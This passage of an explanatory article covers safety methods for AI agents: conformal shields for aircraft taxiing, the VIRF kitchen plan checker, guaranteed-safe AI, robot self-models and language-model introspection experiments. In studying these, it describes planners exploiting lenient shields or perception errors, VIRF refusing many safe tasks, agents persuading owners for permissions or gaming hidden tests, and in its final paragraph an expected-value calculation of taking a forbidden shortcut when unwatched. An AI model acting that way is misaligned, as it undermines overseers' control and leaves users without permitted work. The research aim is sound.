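In the five-strip data, TaxiNet identified the correct strip for 84 per cent of images from the centre, but for only 25 per cent from the far left and 36 per cent from the far right. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest this is because most of its training images came from aircraft following the centre line. A controller that follows that line keeps the aircraft where the network is most accurate, but a planner that gained utility by arriving early might cut the inside of every bend, taking the aircraft towards the edges, where accuracy is lowest.

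Scarbro and colleagues recognise that a shielded agent visits different positions from the randomly acting agent used to collect the calibration data. They suggest collecting new data with the shielded agent, recalibrating and repeating. But each recalibration changes the shield, which changes where the agent goes, and they have not tested whether the process converges.

A planner that searches for high utility also favours situations that look good by mistake. Suppose an aircraft needs a parking stand, all 20 stands are occupied, and the network wrongly reports an occupied stand as free 5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one stand appears free, and the planner will then choose an occupied stand. The network is wrong about 5 per cent of the stands on average, but here it is wrong about every stand the planner chooses. The more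 options the planner considers, the more likely it is to find such an error.

A shield can add to this effect. When the network is uncertain, the sets are large and the shield blocks more actions, so a planner that predicts this has a reason to prefer places where the network is confident. This preference is useful where the confidence is justified. But if wet tarmac makes the network confidently wrong, the planner may prefer wet tarmac because the shield permits more actions there, even if the planner never tampers with the camera.

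### Guarantees that allow for change

Scarbro and Mangal measure the network's error rates separately for each position. The chance of a misreading at the edge stays the same even if the planner sends the aircraft there more often. Their shields use these rates while the aircraft is moving, so the rates serve as a self-model of the accuracy of the agent's perception.

The envelope shield also allows for uncertainty in the rates. In the paper's worked example, the agent believes that it is in state 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise in state 2. It then receives a reading that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest updated probability of state 1 is

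(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and the highest is about 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, a shield that requires a probability of at least 0.5 permits it, and one that requires 0.6 blocks it.

This more cautious shield takes about 83 milliseconds per decision in the taxiing model, compared with 0.009 milliseconds for the single-belief shield. Its guarantee also weakens with every step. If the shield requires a 0.9 probability of safety at each step, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 per cent. In simulations based on TaxiNet's errors, the aircraft avoided failure in 74.5 per cent of runs at that setting.

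Measuring error rates by position helps only if nothing else affects the errors. If pictures blur at speed and the model does not record speed, a planner that taxis faster will raise the error rate in every strip. Scarbro and Mangal use "deployment shift" to mean a change in the error rates themselves, as distinct from a change in where the agent goes. Their intervals guard against deployment shift only while the new rates stay inside them. For a symbolic planner, whether a change counts as one or the other depends on which facts its designers chose to represent.

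Another approach keeps conformal prediction but gives some calibration images more weight. In the example above, images from the edge are five times as common with the planner as they were in calibration, so each should count five times as much. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) takes this approach, starting from a policy that engineers already know to be safe. It notes that these ratios are hard to evaluate when the data have many dimensions. The calculation is easy for two parts of a taxiway, but a colour image of 240 by 320 pixels contains 230,400 numbers, and nobody knows how much more common a particular image will become under a new planner.

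Engineers can also limit how much the agent's behaviour changes. If no event's probability changes by more than ε, coverage falls by at most ε. A small adjustment with ε = 0.02 reduces a 95 per cent guarantee to 93 per cent, while the change in the taxiway example, where ε is 0.4, reduces it to 55 per cent. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) develops a similar method, which calculates the worst shift that a controller update could cause and uses a form of conformal prediction that tolerates it, so that the old controller's safety guarantee carries over to the new one.

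That suits a controller that engineers update in small steps. A planner can change its behaviour far more abruptly, since a new destination may send the aircraft down a taxiway that appears in none of the calibration images.

Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026) point out in *When Environments Shift* that conformal guarantees for motion planning no longer hold when the environment differs from the one that supplied the data. They use a diffusion model, a neural network that generates synthetic data, and widen the conformal regions to allow for differences between its output and reality. Their plans remained safe under several kinds of shift in a simulator. The guarantee still depends on how far the generated data can be from the real data, which is hard to establish for conditions nobody has recorded.

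With an explicit planner, engineers can take the simpler precaution of adding a precondition that keeps the aircraft within, say, 3 metres of the centre line, where they have plenty of calibration images. They can then check that every plan respects it. But the aircraft estimates its distance from the line with the same camera, so a wrong estimate can satisfy the precondition, just as the label `ceramic(cup)` did in the kitchen.

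## Checking plans against a written model of the world

A planner can include a safety rule as a precondition, such as a rule that keeps an aircraft near the centre line. Safety rules can also go in a separate program that checks each finished plan before the agent carries it out. This program needs a model of the world to predict what the plan would do, a definition of what counts as unsafe, and a way to check the prediction against that definition. The planner can then be a neural network that nobody understands, because the agent acts only on plans that pass the check.

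*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a household system of this kind called VIRF (Verifiable Iterative Refinement Framework). A language model proposes plans for kitchen chores, and a logic program checks them. VIRF has learned perception and a symbolic world model but no utility function. It uses symbols only to check plans, whereas the household agent that explored before planning also used them to search for plans. VIRF's self-model covers little more than the robot's actions and which objects the robot has located.

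### Rules about dangerous states

VIRF keeps its general knowledge separate from its facts about a particular kitchen. The facts come from a vision-language model, which lists the objects in an image, labels the material and state of each, and then describes their arrangement. The general knowledge consists of 114 axioms, which are statements the checker treats as true. In simplified notation, one of them defines a dangerous use of a microwave:

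```
unsafe_microwave_use(x)
  x is a microwave
  x is on
  x contains an object whose material is metal
```

The rule describes a dangerous state, so it applies however the object got into the microwave. The checker can also combine the rule with other axioms. If the vision model labels the object only as a pot, the checker can use the axiom that every pot is metal to infer that the rule applies.

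Ninety-two of the axioms came from about 40 documents on kitchen safety, such as guides from fire departments and food agencies. A language model drafted 124 candidates and cited the source sentences for each. Over two days, three experts accepted 63 unchanged, corrected 29 and rejected 32. The researchers wrote another 13 axioms by hand to cover common sense that safety guides leave out, and the remaining 9 describe actions.

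VIRF makes an open-world assumption, which means that it treats a statement as unknown if its checker can neither prove nor disprove it. ME instead treated many missing facts as false. Wu and colleagues consider the open-world assumption essential for a robot whose camera may miss things, since a liquid can be flammable even if nothing has reported that it is. But they point out that the checker has no grounds for rejecting a plan to put a cat in the microwave unless an axiom forbids it. They rely on general axioms, such as one about living things in microwaves, to cover cases that nobody listed.

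### Reasons, questions and refusals

To check a plan, the logic program copies the facts and applies the effects of each action to the copy. After every action, it looks for anything in a dangerous state. If it finds something, it reports the step, the rule and the facts that triggered the rule.

In the paper's example, the language model plans to microwave soup in a metal pot. It receives a report that the microwave would be on with a metal object inside, and writes a new plan in which the robot first pours the soup into a glass bowl. Without that explanation, the model would have had to guess why its plan was rejected.

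If the checker lacks a fact it needs, such as what is in a spray bottle, VIRF asks the user, adds the answer to its facts and checks again. It can detect a wrong answer only if the answer contradicts another fact. Wu and colleagues accept that a robot that asks too often would be annoying, and suggest that it consult a second vision model or look again before asking.

Whether VIRF asks a question can depend on how the vision model labels objects. One published rule treats an object labelled "unknown material" inside a running microwave as a danger. The checking procedure printed in the paper approves any plan from which it derives no danger, so it could approve a plan to microwave an object that has no material label.

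VIRF can also refuse a task. In one test image, bottles of ammonia and bleach stand beside a dirty sink, and the user asks the robot to clean the sink with the available cleaners. VIRF refuses because the two chemicals can produce toxic gas. Its rule treats the bottles as dangerous whenever they are close together, so under the published procedure, even a plan to separate them would fail if they were still together after its first step. Refusing leaves the bottles where they are, so it is safe only if they can safely stay there.

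### Results in simulated kitchens

Wu and colleagues tested VIRF on 210 tasks in 28 simulated kitchens, which they took from a benchmark called SafeAgentBench and corrected. Some of the original tasks were impossible, and some safety labels were wrong. For example, the researchers relabelled tasks that involved microwaving whole potatoes, which can explode. Every method in this table used Gemini 2.5 as its planner:

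| Method | Plans with a hazardous action | Tasks completed | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.5% |
| Planner that reasons step by step | 9.8% | 59.1% | 14.4% |
| Planner with a second model as critic | 7.6% | 57.3% | 18.9% |
| Planner with the rules in its instructions | 0.9% | 70.5% | 21.4% |
| Step-by-step planner with one report from the checker | 0.0% | 76.8% | 14.4% |
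| VIRF without reasons for rejection | 0.0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
| VIRF with document rules only | 11.0% | 57.8% | 15.5% |
| VIRF with handwritten rules only | 1.0% | 70.4% | 23.7% |
| VIRF | 0.0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |

The clearest result is that the planner did better when the checker explained why a plan was invalid. When the checker replied only that a plan was invalid, the planner gave up on a third of the safe tasks. With full reports, it gave up on a fifth, and its task completion rate was 14 percentage points higher. A single report worked almost as well as the full dialogue, but the researchers gave that report only for tasks the planner had previously got wrong, and that information would not be available to a robot in a home.

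The evidence that a checker is safer than written instructions is weaker. Giving the planner the rules reduced the hazard rate from 11.9 to 0.9 per cent, which leaves only one or two hazardous plans for a checker to catch. VIRF's hazard rate was zero, but it refused many tasks, so that rate covers at most 168 plans, assuming one run per task. Its true hazard rate could therefore be as high as about 1.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. VIRF also received a hand-corrected description of each kitchen, while the planner with written rules did not, so some of VIRF's advantage in completed tasks may come from better information.

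The 13 handwritten rules accounted for most of the effect in these tests. The 92 rules taken from documents made little difference on their own, partly because the simulator contains no children or raw meat, so many of the hazards they describe could not occur.

Results also depended on the planner:

| Planner | Hazardous plans, alone | Tasks completed, alone | Hazardous plans, VIRF | Tasks completed, VIRF |
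|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 46.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen, 72 billion parameters | 11.0% | 36.0% | 1.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 11.9% | 56.8% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

With the 7-billion-parameter planner, VIRF completed no tasks and refused 97.9 per cent of the safe tasks. Wu and colleagues conclude that a planner must already be fairly capable to use the reports. A low hazard rate means little unless the system also completes tasks, as with the shielded aircraft that hardly moved.

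The 1.3 per cent for the larger Qwen model is surprising, because a checker with fixed rules should reject a hazardous plan whichever model wrote it. Some plans evidently passed the check but counted as hazardous in the evaluation. Gemini may therefore have scored zero partly because it never proposed the hazards that the checker misses.

### The glass bowl

All these results were obtained with correct facts about the kitchen, because a person had checked and corrected each description. In a separate test on 30 scenes, VIRF's vision system scored 76.3 per cent for naming the objects present, on a measure that penalises both missed and invented objects. That test did not measure how well the system identified materials, on which many of the safety rules depend.

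The researchers introduced errors into three scenes: a plate was both plastic and metallic, a cleaning fluid had unknown contents, and the knife for slicing a tomato was missing. VIRF responded safely each time. But all three errors show up in the facts, as a contradiction, an "unknown" or a missing object, whereas a believable wrong label would not show up there.

Wu and colleagues give an example of such a label. A vision model may confuse transparent glass with clear plastic, which tolerates much less heat. In the soup example, this mistake would lead the robot to pour the soup into a plastic bowl and heat it. The robot would make this change in response to the checker's report, and the new plan would pass the check. They warn that the word "verifiable" may lead people to trust the system too much, since the system cannot protect against risks that its rules leave out.

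### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a similar structure for AI systems in general, including ones more capable than people. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in such systems. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

Their approach has three components:

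- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and how uncertain those effects are.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

The guarantee may be a proof that the system never breaks the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it will. People need to trust the model, the specification and the verifier, but, as in VIRF, they do not need to understand the network that produces the plans. The verifier can be fairly simple, because an untrusted AI system can find the proof, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

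Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The scales run from 0 to 5 for world models, 0 to 7 for specifications and 0 to 10 for verifiers. These are some of the levels:

| Component | Lower level | Intermediate level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can interpret | 3: models of cause and probability that experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics |
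| Specification | 2: ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets | 4: logical rules whose terms get their meaning from neural networks | 7: everything people might want, in every situation |
| Verifier | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure |

Level 5, the highest for world models, uses no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above.

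VIRF's components differ in strength. Its checker is close to level 9 for a single plan, since it finds every danger that follows logically from the axioms and facts. Its specification is about level 4, because a neural network determines what counts as metal. Its world model has no probabilities, so it cannot be used to calculate the chance that an approved plan will cause harm in a real kitchen.

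### How far a proof can reach

The main objection to this programme is that a proof about the world is only as reliable as the model behind it. The steel cup in the microwave is a physical example. Social outcomes are even harder to model. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on that person's circumstances and what they do next, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss these difficulties and themselves raise the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough.

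Part of their reply is that the guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a plan that is safe according to the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>

If ε is 1 in 1,000, this gives about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000, which a busy household robot might take in a day. The guarantee also still depends on testing, because engineers have to find out what ε is. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is no more than 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 error-free steps that resemble the ones the robot will take later. VIRF's results do not help with this, because its facts carry no probabilities.

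Another reply is to use conservative models. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest that the model allow for a range of behaviour and that the verifier check every case. Suppose a robot carrying hot soup moves at up to 0.5 metres per second and can stop within one second. If people move at no more than 2 metres per second, a robot that starts to stop whenever someone comes within 2.5 metres will stop before they meet. The proof doesn't depend on predicting where anyone will go. But it fails if a child runs faster than 2 metres per second, and in a small kitchen the robot could rarely move.

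VIRF's axiom that every pot is metal is a simple assumption of this kind. It is cautious for microwaves, because at worst the robot refuses to use a ceramic pot. It would be unsafe for a rule about glass on a hot stove, because the checker would treat a glass pot as metal and miss the danger. Engineers therefore need to check an assumption against each rule it affects.

Proponents can also limit the domain. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers already write adequate models for aircraft controllers, where they know or control the conditions, and that one system can combine strong models of its hardware with weaker models of people. VIRF offers some support for limiting the domain, because in a simulated kitchen with correct facts, a short list of rules prevented nearly all the hazards that the evaluation counted. Yet the people who wrote the benchmark had overlooked the exploding potatoes,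 so people can miss hazards even in one room. The household robot in the 2024 paper's example has to ensure that no harm comes to people, which is far more than a list of kitchen hazards can cover.

Another argument is that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. Like Richens and colleagues' theorem, this argument supports the existence of such models but doesn't show that people could read or check them.

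Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but a test in a real kitchen can reveal problems that a proof would miss because nobody thought to put them in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using proofs alongside tests, with a runtime monitor and a backup system like those that Dennis and Fisher proposed for cruise control.

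### The UK programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has been applying some of these ideas since 2024. An early version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The programme's leaders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

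The plan changed in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explains that he stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for this work because general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. He also extended the planned tools beyond the control of physical systems to areas such as software and hardware verification. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

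Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, now directs the programme. In its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she explains that the £18 million intended for training specialised AI went to the tools instead. She also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient. It is due to end in late 2027.

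The tools include languages for modelling systems that combine software, physics and chance, and a database in which many AI agents can build and check proofs at once. Other teams are studying how people can inspect specifications, and who should decide which risks are acceptable. Ammann expects this inspection to matter more as AI systems produce more of the proofs, because trust will then depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Critics make a similar point about models, and her answer is to make the specifications and assumptions easier for people to examine.

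The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

ARIA's stated reasons for this focus are urgency and faster feedback, but the objection about models is also weaker in this field. A proof about a program can refer to the program's actual code, so it doesn't have to rely on a description the way a proof about a bowl of soup does. The code still runs on physical hardware, though, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have exploited the hardware's physical properties to break into formally verified systems.

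## Self-models built from evidence: a robot's body and a language-model agent

People wrote most of the self-models described so far, and such a model stays wrong if its writers made a mistake or the agent has changed since. ME, for example, kept predicting that it would sleep twice as long as it did. A robot can instead infer its own shape by moving and observing the results. A language-model agent, which uses a language model to plan and operate tools, could keep a record of its abilities based on past results. It might also report directly on activity inside its network, though the evidence for this is much weaker.

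### A robot that tests rival models of its body

In 2006, Hod Lipson's research group at Cornell University built a four-legged robot that had to work out how its own parts fitted together. It had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured the tilt of its body. Its program considered any flat arrangement of eight limbs, and it learned in a loop:

1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
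2. The program generates 15 simulated bodies that come close to reproducing the readings so far.
3. It searches for the movement on which these models disagree most.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the program uses the new reading to improve the models.

Suppose one model of the robot's body has a long right leg and another has a short one. Both predict the same tilt when the robot lifts its left leg, but they predict tilts of 15 and 8 degrees when it pushes down with its right leg. The robot learns more by pushing down, because the resulting tilt can help it choose between the models.

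After 16 movements, the program used the best model to search for gaits in simulation, avoiding the hundreds or thousands of physical attempts that learning to walk by trial and error can take. The gaits it found moved the real robot forward, though not always as far as the model predicted.

The researchers compared this method with two that used random movements, with 30 runs of each:

| How the robot chose its movements | Runs that found the right arrangement | Average model error | Average error in leg length after damage |
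|---|---|---|---|
| At random, with all the modelling at the end | 7 | 9.6 cm | 5.6 cm |
| At random, with modelling after each movement | 8 | 9.7 cm | 4.6 cm |
| Where the models disagreed most | 13 | 7.3 cm | 2.2 cm |

With so few runs, the difference in how often the robot found the right arrangement could be due to chance, but the differences in error are too large for that.

For the damage test, the researchers removed the lower part of one leg. The robot went through the loop again, inferred that the leg was shorter, and found a new way to walk. This problem was easier than the original because the program started from the best model from the earlier runs and allowed only changes in limb size.

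Even with well-chosen movements, 17 of the 30 original runs ended with the wrong arrangement. The robot could not look at itself to check, but it could measure how much its models disagreed. Runs with more disagreement tended to have larger errors, with a correlation of about 0.43. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but the correlation is too weak for agreement among the models to show that they are right.

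### Learning a body from cameras

Lipson's later work, at Columbia University, replaced the simulated bodies with neural networks. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict the distance from a given point in space to a robot arm's surface, based on the arm's joint angles. Five depth cameras recorded the arm's shape as it moved at random. The researchers collected 7,888 poses at about eight seconds each, or roughly 17.5 hours of movement.

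A planner can use the network to find a safe path. It starts from the arm's current pose and builds a tree of possible poses until one branch reaches the target. For each pose, it queries the network at points on the obstacle's surface and rejects the pose if the arm would touch any of them. This planner works with geometry and has no symbols, but a symbolic planner could use the same network to check a precondition such as `fits(arm, gap)`, which would ground the symbol in something measurable.

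The model was accurate to about 1 per cent of the arm's workspace. In a simulated test with 100 targets and an obstacle, the planner found 95 paths that it predicted would be free of collisions, and 92 of them were. The true collision rate for such paths could be as high as about 8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Engineers could lower this rate by having the planner treat every obstacle as slightly larger than it is, but the arm would then have fewer paths through narrow spaces.

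Chen and colleagues also changed the real arm in two ways. They disconnected one motor, which left its joint stuck at 90 degrees, and they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. Both changes made the network's predictions noticeably worse. To find the cause, they used a program that searched for the joint angles that best explained the camera recordings. With the motor disconnected, one inferred angle stayed near 90 degrees whatever the command. With the stick attached, all the inferred angles matched the commands, so the program attributed the errors to a change in the arm's shape. This diagnosis is more specific than the capability monitoring in Dennis and Fisher's design, which can record that an action failed but does not identify the broken part.

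The network needed 50 new examples and about eight minutes of retraining to recover. However, the program could choose between only two diagnoses, so if someone knocked a camera out of place, it might report a change in the arm.

In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) trained a robot arm's self-model using one ordinary camera. Their network predicts which points in space the arm fills and which of those the camera can see, and a program uses these predictions to draw the arm's silhouette. Training reduces the difference between the drawn silhouette and the real one. With 10,000 images for training and validation, the network learned enough for the arm to trace a spiral in the air and move around obstacles whose positions the planner already had. When the researchers fitted a bent link, the predictions stopped matching the arm, and retraining on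 new images brought them closer again.

Two different bodies can have the same silhouette, so a matching silhouette does not prove that the three-dimensional model is right. The arm turned at its base, which reduced this problem by showing the camera many sides. But Hu and colleagues measured accuracy only on two-dimensional images, which they describe as a compromise. They also painted the arm and placed it against a plain background. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) tests the method with noisy images and cluttered scenes, and adds a step that cleans the images and separates the robot from its surroundings.

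An outside camera is also inconvenient for a robot that walks around. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) describes a legged robot with a camera on its body. The robot detects damaged parts by comparing the motion it predicted with the motion it infers from the images.

### SARSI: a record that the agent cannot rewrite

A language-model agent has no body to photograph, but evidence for its self-model can come from its successes and failures. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes SARSI, a design in which an agent keeps a versioned record of itself and uses it to decide what to do and how to improve. The paper, dated July 2026, reports no implementation or experiments.

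The record has eleven parts, and the language model does not have the final word on any of the facts in this table:

| Part of the record | What it contains | Where the facts come from |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Mission, owner's goal, current task | Contracts signed by the owner or a governance service |
| Competence | Chance of success at each type of task | Hidden tests and verified results |
| Uncertainty | Confidence in claims, tools and completion | Past outcomes and calibration models |
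| Authority | Available tools, credentials and resource limits | A policy engine, a tool registry and a credential service |
| Development | Earlier versions, failures and changes | Audit logs and evaluation reports |

Yang suggests representing an agent's competence at each type of task as a Beta distribution, a standard way to estimate an unknown success rate. The simplest version starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, then adds each verified result. After 18 successes and 2 failures, the estimated chance of success is 19/22, or about 0.86. If engineers change the language model or its tools, old results should count for less until new tests confirm them.

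The agent then picks the permitted action with the highest value of

P(success) × V − risk − cost

where V is the value of succeeding. Suppose repairing a program is worth 10, and the risk and cost of trying are 1 each. Doing the job itself is then worth about 6.6 to the agent. Handing it to a specialist with a 0.95 chance of success, a risk of 1 and a cost of 3 is worth 5.5, so the agent does the job itself. But if its record came from easier programs and its real chance is only 0.6, doing the job itself is worth 4, and it should have handed the job over.

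SARSI also labels each important claim as observed, retrieved, computed, inferred, assumed, unknown or conflicting, so the agent would not treat missing facts about itself as false, as ME does. If the evidence is old or contradictory, the agent should become less confident.

The agent may propose changes to its own instructions, skills or planning methods, but a separate system tests them. That system accepts a change only if performance on held-out tests improves by a set amount, safety and risk stay within limits, the change adds no unapproved permissions, and the old version can be restored. The agent cannot write to its permissions, the evaluation criteria, the audit log or the shutdown mechanism. For high-risk agents, Yang puts these components on a separate machine or behind another security barrier. If a policy is missing or a credential has expired, the system blocks the action.

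These controls are more promising than relying on the agent's account of itself, and engineers could verify some of them as ordinary software. But an agent that cannot write to a record may still influence what others put in it. It could persuade its owner to grant more permissions, or propose changes that do well only on the kinds of task the tests include. Yang accepts that hidden tests may be incomplete, and that an agent may exploit conditions they do not cover.

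### Three measures of self-knowledge

SARSI gets its facts from outside the language model because a fluent self-description can be false. Researchers can test a model's self-knowledge by asking it to predict whether it will succeed at a task, report a state inside its network, or give the true cause of a choice. A model that passes one of these tests may fail the others. For example, an agent might correctly predict that it will fail a third of its spreadsheet tasks but be unable to explain why.

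Predictions of success are the easiest to check. Yang proposes the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. If an agent gives itself a 0.9 chance on each of ten tasks and succeeds at six, it scores 0.33. If it had predicted 0.6 each time, it would have scored 0.24. SARSI has no scores yet, since nobody has reported building it.

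Other researchers have tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour, a related skill. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained for the task predicted its own behaviour better than another model with the same information did. This suggests that the model used something unavailable to the other model. But Singh and colleagues point out that it may simply have simulated its own answer, as a person might predict their choice from a menu by choosing.

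### Planting a concept in the network

To test reports of internal states, researchers need to know what those states are. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, therefore added a known state to a Claude model. Lindsey first recorded the model's activations, the numbers that represent its internal activity, as it responded to a request such as "Tell me about dust." Subtracting the average activations for other words left a pattern that represented dust. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

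A trial counted as a success only if the model's answer was coherent, reported detecting a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it reported none. The patterns did not make it answer unrelated questions with "yes" more often, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the result.

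At these rates, a report is much more informative than silence. Suppose half of all trials contain an injection, and the model detects and reports 20 per cent of these injections and never reports one falsely. A report then proves that there was an injection, but silence lowers the chance of one only from 50 to 44 per cent. Reports are less reliable when injections are rare. After 100 trials without a false report, the true false-positive rate could still be 3 per cent. At that rate, if one conversation in 100 contained an injection, only about 6 per cent of reports would be correct.

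The model also did much worse without the explanation. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but the model seemed to recognise the concept in just 2 of 50 answers.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found similar results in Google's Gemma 3 and other open models, whose networks researchers can inspect. Before it was trained to respond to users, Gemma reported injections about as often when there were none as when there were some. Snapshots of another model, OLMo, show that the ability to detect injections appeared during preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. Removing an internal pattern associated with refusing requests made Gemma report far more injections, but also some that had not happened.

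In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model nearly always denied injections, even though its internal activity contained clear signs of them. The signs grew weaker in the last layers, just before the answer. Giving the model a document that argued AI introspection was possible made it report many more.

| Model | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports one when there is none |
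|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | About 20%, with the concept named | 0 of 100 trials |
| Gemma before post-training (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | About 40% | 42.3% |
| Gemma after post-training | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma with the refusal pattern removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | 0.3% | Not stated |
| Qwen with the document | 39.9% | 0.6 points higher than without it |

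The models cannot be ranked from these rows because the concepts, prompts and scoring rules differ between rows. But the changes within each model show that a low hit rate may reflect how the model has learned to answer as well as what information its network contains.

### Introspection or an alarm?

A model could also pass these tests by noticing something odd, without recognising a change to its own activations. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept but nobody altered its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could often tell injections from ordinary trials, but when they had no option to report a manipulated prompt, they often labelled the manipulated prompts as injections. When they had that option, Llama performed close to chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

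Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, which might do better. Their result still weakens the original evidence, because a general alarm for unusual activity would give the same pattern of answers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced detection in Gemma to features that respond to a disturbance and suppress other features that would normally produce the answer "no". This rules out some simpler explanations, but not a general alarm, which could work in the same way.

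Naming an injected concept relies on largely different parts of Gemma's network from detecting the injection, so a model might detect an injection without identifying the concept. As Singh and colleagues explain, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), by Lederman and Mahowald, argues that models do this. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that their Qwen model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had injected, up from 0.61 bits without the encouraging document. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would carry about 3.17 bits.

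Singh and colleagues also examined experiments in which models predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. They trained simple classifiers on only the representations of the input words, before the model had processed them in context. These classifiers did as well as the models or better, so a model could have succeeded without access to its later internal states. To show introspection, a model has to do better than an observer who has only the input.

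An alarm may be enough to detect faults. A smoke alarm is useful even though it cannot distinguish burning toast from a burning house, provided someone checks. A person who wants to know why an agent made a choice needs more information than an alarm gives.

### The true cause of a choice

A 2025 experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues summarise, comes closest to testing models' reports of what causes their decisions. The researchers trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making decisions, then asked them what the weights were. The researchers could check the answers against the weights they had set, and the answers were accurate.

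But the models may have stored facts about their trained habits instead of observing what caused each decision. Suppose an agent has learned to put price before quality and can report this correctly. If a misleading advertisement later causes it to buy the more expensive product, its stored description would still be that it puts price first.

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a model's report about itself can be based on internal evidence and still be false. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's previous answer and asked about it. The model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before that answer, the model accepted the word as intentional, even though Lindsey had written it.

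Engineers can check a robot's model of its arm with a ruler, but they can't measure an agent's motives that way. If a purchasing agent says it chose a supplier because of the price, engineers can change the price and see whether the choice changes. If it doesn't, the explanation is doubtful. If it does, price made a difference, but the agent might have wanted to save money or might have expected its supervisor to check the price. Both motives could produce the same choices in every test the engineers ran, so telling them apart would require independent evidence about the mechanism that made the choice.

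An explicit planner provides much of that view. To check whether the dirty lens caused the doorway robot's detour, an engineer can change the lens's recorded state to "clean" and rerun the calculation. For a choice made inside a language model, researchers would first have to identify the relevant processes in the network.

### When self-knowledge helps and when it harms

An accurate self-model is useful in ordinary work. A robot with a good model of its arm can avoid collisions and identify a dead motor. An agent with an accurate estimate of its success rate can hand over a job it would probably get wrong.

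The same ability to model itself and its situation could help an agent evade oversight. None of these introspection experiments measured whether it does, and Lindsey only speculates that introspection might make deception or scheming easier. To calculate the incentive, suppose an agent gains 10 from a forbidden shortcut when unwatched but loses 50 when inspectors are watching, and they watch a quarter of its tasks. Taking the shortcut every time would lose it an average of 5 per task, so it does better to follow the rules.

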